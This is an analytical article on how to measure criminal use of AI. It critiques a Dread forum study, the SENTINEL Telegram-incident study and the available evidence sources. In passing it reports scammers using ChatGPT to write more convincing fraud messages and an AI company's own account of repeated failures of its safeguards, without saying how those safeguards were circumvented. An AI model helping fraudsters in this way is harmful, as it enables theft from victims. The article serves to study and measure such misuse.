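Victims know what they lost but often don't know how the criminal worked. Sundriyal and colleagues cite FBI figures for 2025 of more than 22,000 complaints about AI-enabled fraud, with reported losses above $893 million, or about $40,000 per complaint. Many victims of the dating-app studio may never have suspected they were talking to a machine, so even those who complained might not have mentioned AI.

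Better writing also removes a clue that victims once relied on. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes scammers who used ChatGPT to write messages that were more engaging and looked less like the work of non-native speakers. Victims may also wrongly blame AI for a call from a skilled human impersonator, or for an investment scheme that only claimed to use AI.

### Use or only talk on Dread

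Sundriyal and colleagues searched nine boards on the dark-web forum Dread for AI terms, using data from February 2018 to January 2026. They divided fraud into six stages, from acquiring technical skills to laundering the money, and assigned each board to one stage.

| Stage | Subject of the boards | Posts and comments | AI mentions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Hacking | 65,332 | 682 | 1.04% |
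| Data acquisition | Stolen cards | 102,059 | 96 | 0.09% |
| Technique | Fraud methods, refund fraud | 171,290 | 286 | 0.17% |
| Identity | Fake documents | 16,645 | 30 | 0.18% |
| Execution | Banks | 6,467 | 3 | 0.05% |
| Extraction | Money laundering | 11,231 | 5 | 0.04% |

The last two stages contain only eight AI mentions, partly because they produce few messages of any kind. They would contain about 25 if AI came up as often as on the other boards apart from hacking, and about 17 at the rate of the stolen-card boards. AI therefore comes up less often in the last two stages, but the gap is much smaller than a comparison with the hacking board suggests.

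Sundriyal and colleagues conclude that AI talk is concentrated in the three preparatory stages. The table also fits a simpler description, that the hacking board differs from all the others. AI terms are slightly more common on the boards about fake documents, which the researchers place among the later stages, than on those about fraud methods. This is plausible because image generators can help produce fake documents. The search terms also appear to include "KYC verification", an ordinary banking term for identity checks, so a few of the matches may be unrelated to AI.

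The first AI mention on the banking board came 18 months after ChatGPT's release, and the first on the laundering board came after 27 months. The researchers offer these delays as a preliminary estimate of how much warning the earlier stages provide. Eight mentions, three on the banking board and five on the laundering board, are too few to support that estimate. If the three banking mentions had fallen at random between ChatGPT's release and the end of the study, the first would still have come at least 18 months after the release about 15% of the time. The 27-month delay is less likely to be chance, unless several of the laundering mentions came from the same conversation.

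The researchers say they can't tell whether the low figures reflect limited use, slow adoption or reluctance to discuss live operations. There is good reason to expect limited use in laundering, since a chatbot can't supply a bank account or a person willing to collect cash. But reluctance to talk could also partly explain the low figures. Posts about banks typically receive only two comments, and the researchers think much of the business continues in private messages.

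Routine use may also go unmentioned, as the decline in forum threads about AI-written articles suggested. On the hacking board, posts about AI receive about as many comments as other posts. On the stolen-card boards, they receive a median of eight comments, compared with four for other posts. The researchers interpret the higher number as a novelty effect.

The provider cases show that criminals use AI while defrauding people, particularly in conversations with victims. Dread's banking and laundering boards are a poor place to look for evidence of this, because romance and investment scams work differently from the bank fraud discussed there. The eight mentions are therefore good evidence that people on these two boards rarely discuss AI, but weak evidence of how often fraudsters use it.

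### Matching messages to real incidents

A stronger test would compare channel messages with a dated list of crimes. *SENTINEL* (Saeed and Huang, 2025) did this for cyberattacks in general. The study collected 365,471 messages from 16 public Telegram groups and channels, nearly two thirds of them from a single group. It took 6,957 incidents from Hackmageddon, a website that compiles a timeline of attacks from news and other public reports.

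Their software converted each day's messages into numbers representing their meaning, then added information from linked days, one day or one week apart. It then classified each day by whether the timeline contained at least one incident on that day. It was right for 91% of the test days, with an F1 score of 0.89. A version that used only the text of the day's messages was right for 85%.

Saeed and Huang call this early detection, but their test matches messages to incidents on the same day. They also split the days into training and test sets without keeping them in date order, so the software could learn from the days just before and after a test day. A forecast would train on earlier months and predict incidents in later ones. Many of the groups consist of security professionals or people who follow the subject, and they may be discussing attacks already in the news.

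The paper doesn't report how many days had no incident, so the 91% is hard to interpret. Spread over the 30 months from January 2023 to June 2025, 6,957 incidents would average almost eight a day. Some records lacked a usable date, but if most days still had an incident, a program that always answered "yes" might have done as well.

Nobody has a comparable timeline for AI misuse, and building one would be much harder. A cyberattack often has a visible effect, such as stolen data on a public site or a service that stops working. But it may look the same whether or not the attacker used AI, so news reports rarely show whether AI was involved. Hackmageddon's list includes only nine deepfake incidents, where the use of AI is unusually obvious. Public databases of AI incidents have the same problem because they rely heavily on news reports.

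Providers can confirm that someone used AI, but they publish selected cases in batches. For example, the dating-app activity took place in April 2026 and appeared in a report in September. Many case descriptions give no exact dates, and some identify no victim. If a monitoring team compared its message counts with such reports, it might find only that both rise when providers and journalists pay more attention to AI crime.

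A usable timeline would need the dates when each case began, ended and was discovered, the type of crime, and the evidence that AI was involved. Providers could publish this without naming anyone, after a delay of several months if necessary. They should include routine cases as well as striking ones, and record changes in their detection methods. Researchers could then test whether messages about a particular kind of AI crime tend to increase before the cases do.

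### Which source answers which question

| Source | Is it on offer? | Does it work? | Who uses it? | How much harm? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and forums | Strong | Weak without a test | Usernames, mostly of sellers | Very weak |
| AI providers' records | Weak | Strong on whether the model complied | Strong for direct accounts, weak through relays | Weak once the output leaves the platform |
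| Break-in and malware analysis | Very weak | Strong if malware calls a model | Sometimes a known group | Strong for individual victims |
| Police cases | Strong if police seize sales records | Strong, but late | Strong for people charged | Strong for losses proved in court |
| Decoy servers | None | Weak | Internet addresses only | None |
| Victim reports | None | Weak | Weak | Strong on losses, weak on AI's role |

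Security vendors gain from a large and growing threat, and AI companies also have an interest in how others read this evidence. They want to show that they catch criminals, and a case they missed may never become public. Anthropic's report also supports several of the company's commercial positions by warning customers away from discount resellers, accusing Chinese competitors of copying its models, and arguing for limiting advanced biology features to approved users. But it also describes repeated failures of Anthropic's safeguards, which makes it more credible than a list of successes would be.

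Google has both kinds of interest because it sells AI models and Mandiant's services. It also monitors the market for criminal AI tools, so its reports may combine channel evidence with its own records. Academic researchers need results they can publish and usually study places they can enter, such as public forums. Police prefer to publicise arrests. A victim may overstate a loss in the hope of compensation, or be too embarrassed to report it.

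Agreement between sources is most useful when each has its own evidence. In June 2026, Anthropic banned an account that was building a surveillance platform, and linked it to the company S2T. The platform's features closely matched those in a leaked S2T brochure that the journalism network Forbidden Stories had described in 2023. Anthropic's evidence came from the account's activity, not from the brochure. By contrast, an academic paper that repeats the FBI's figure for AI-enabled fraud adds no independent evidence for it.
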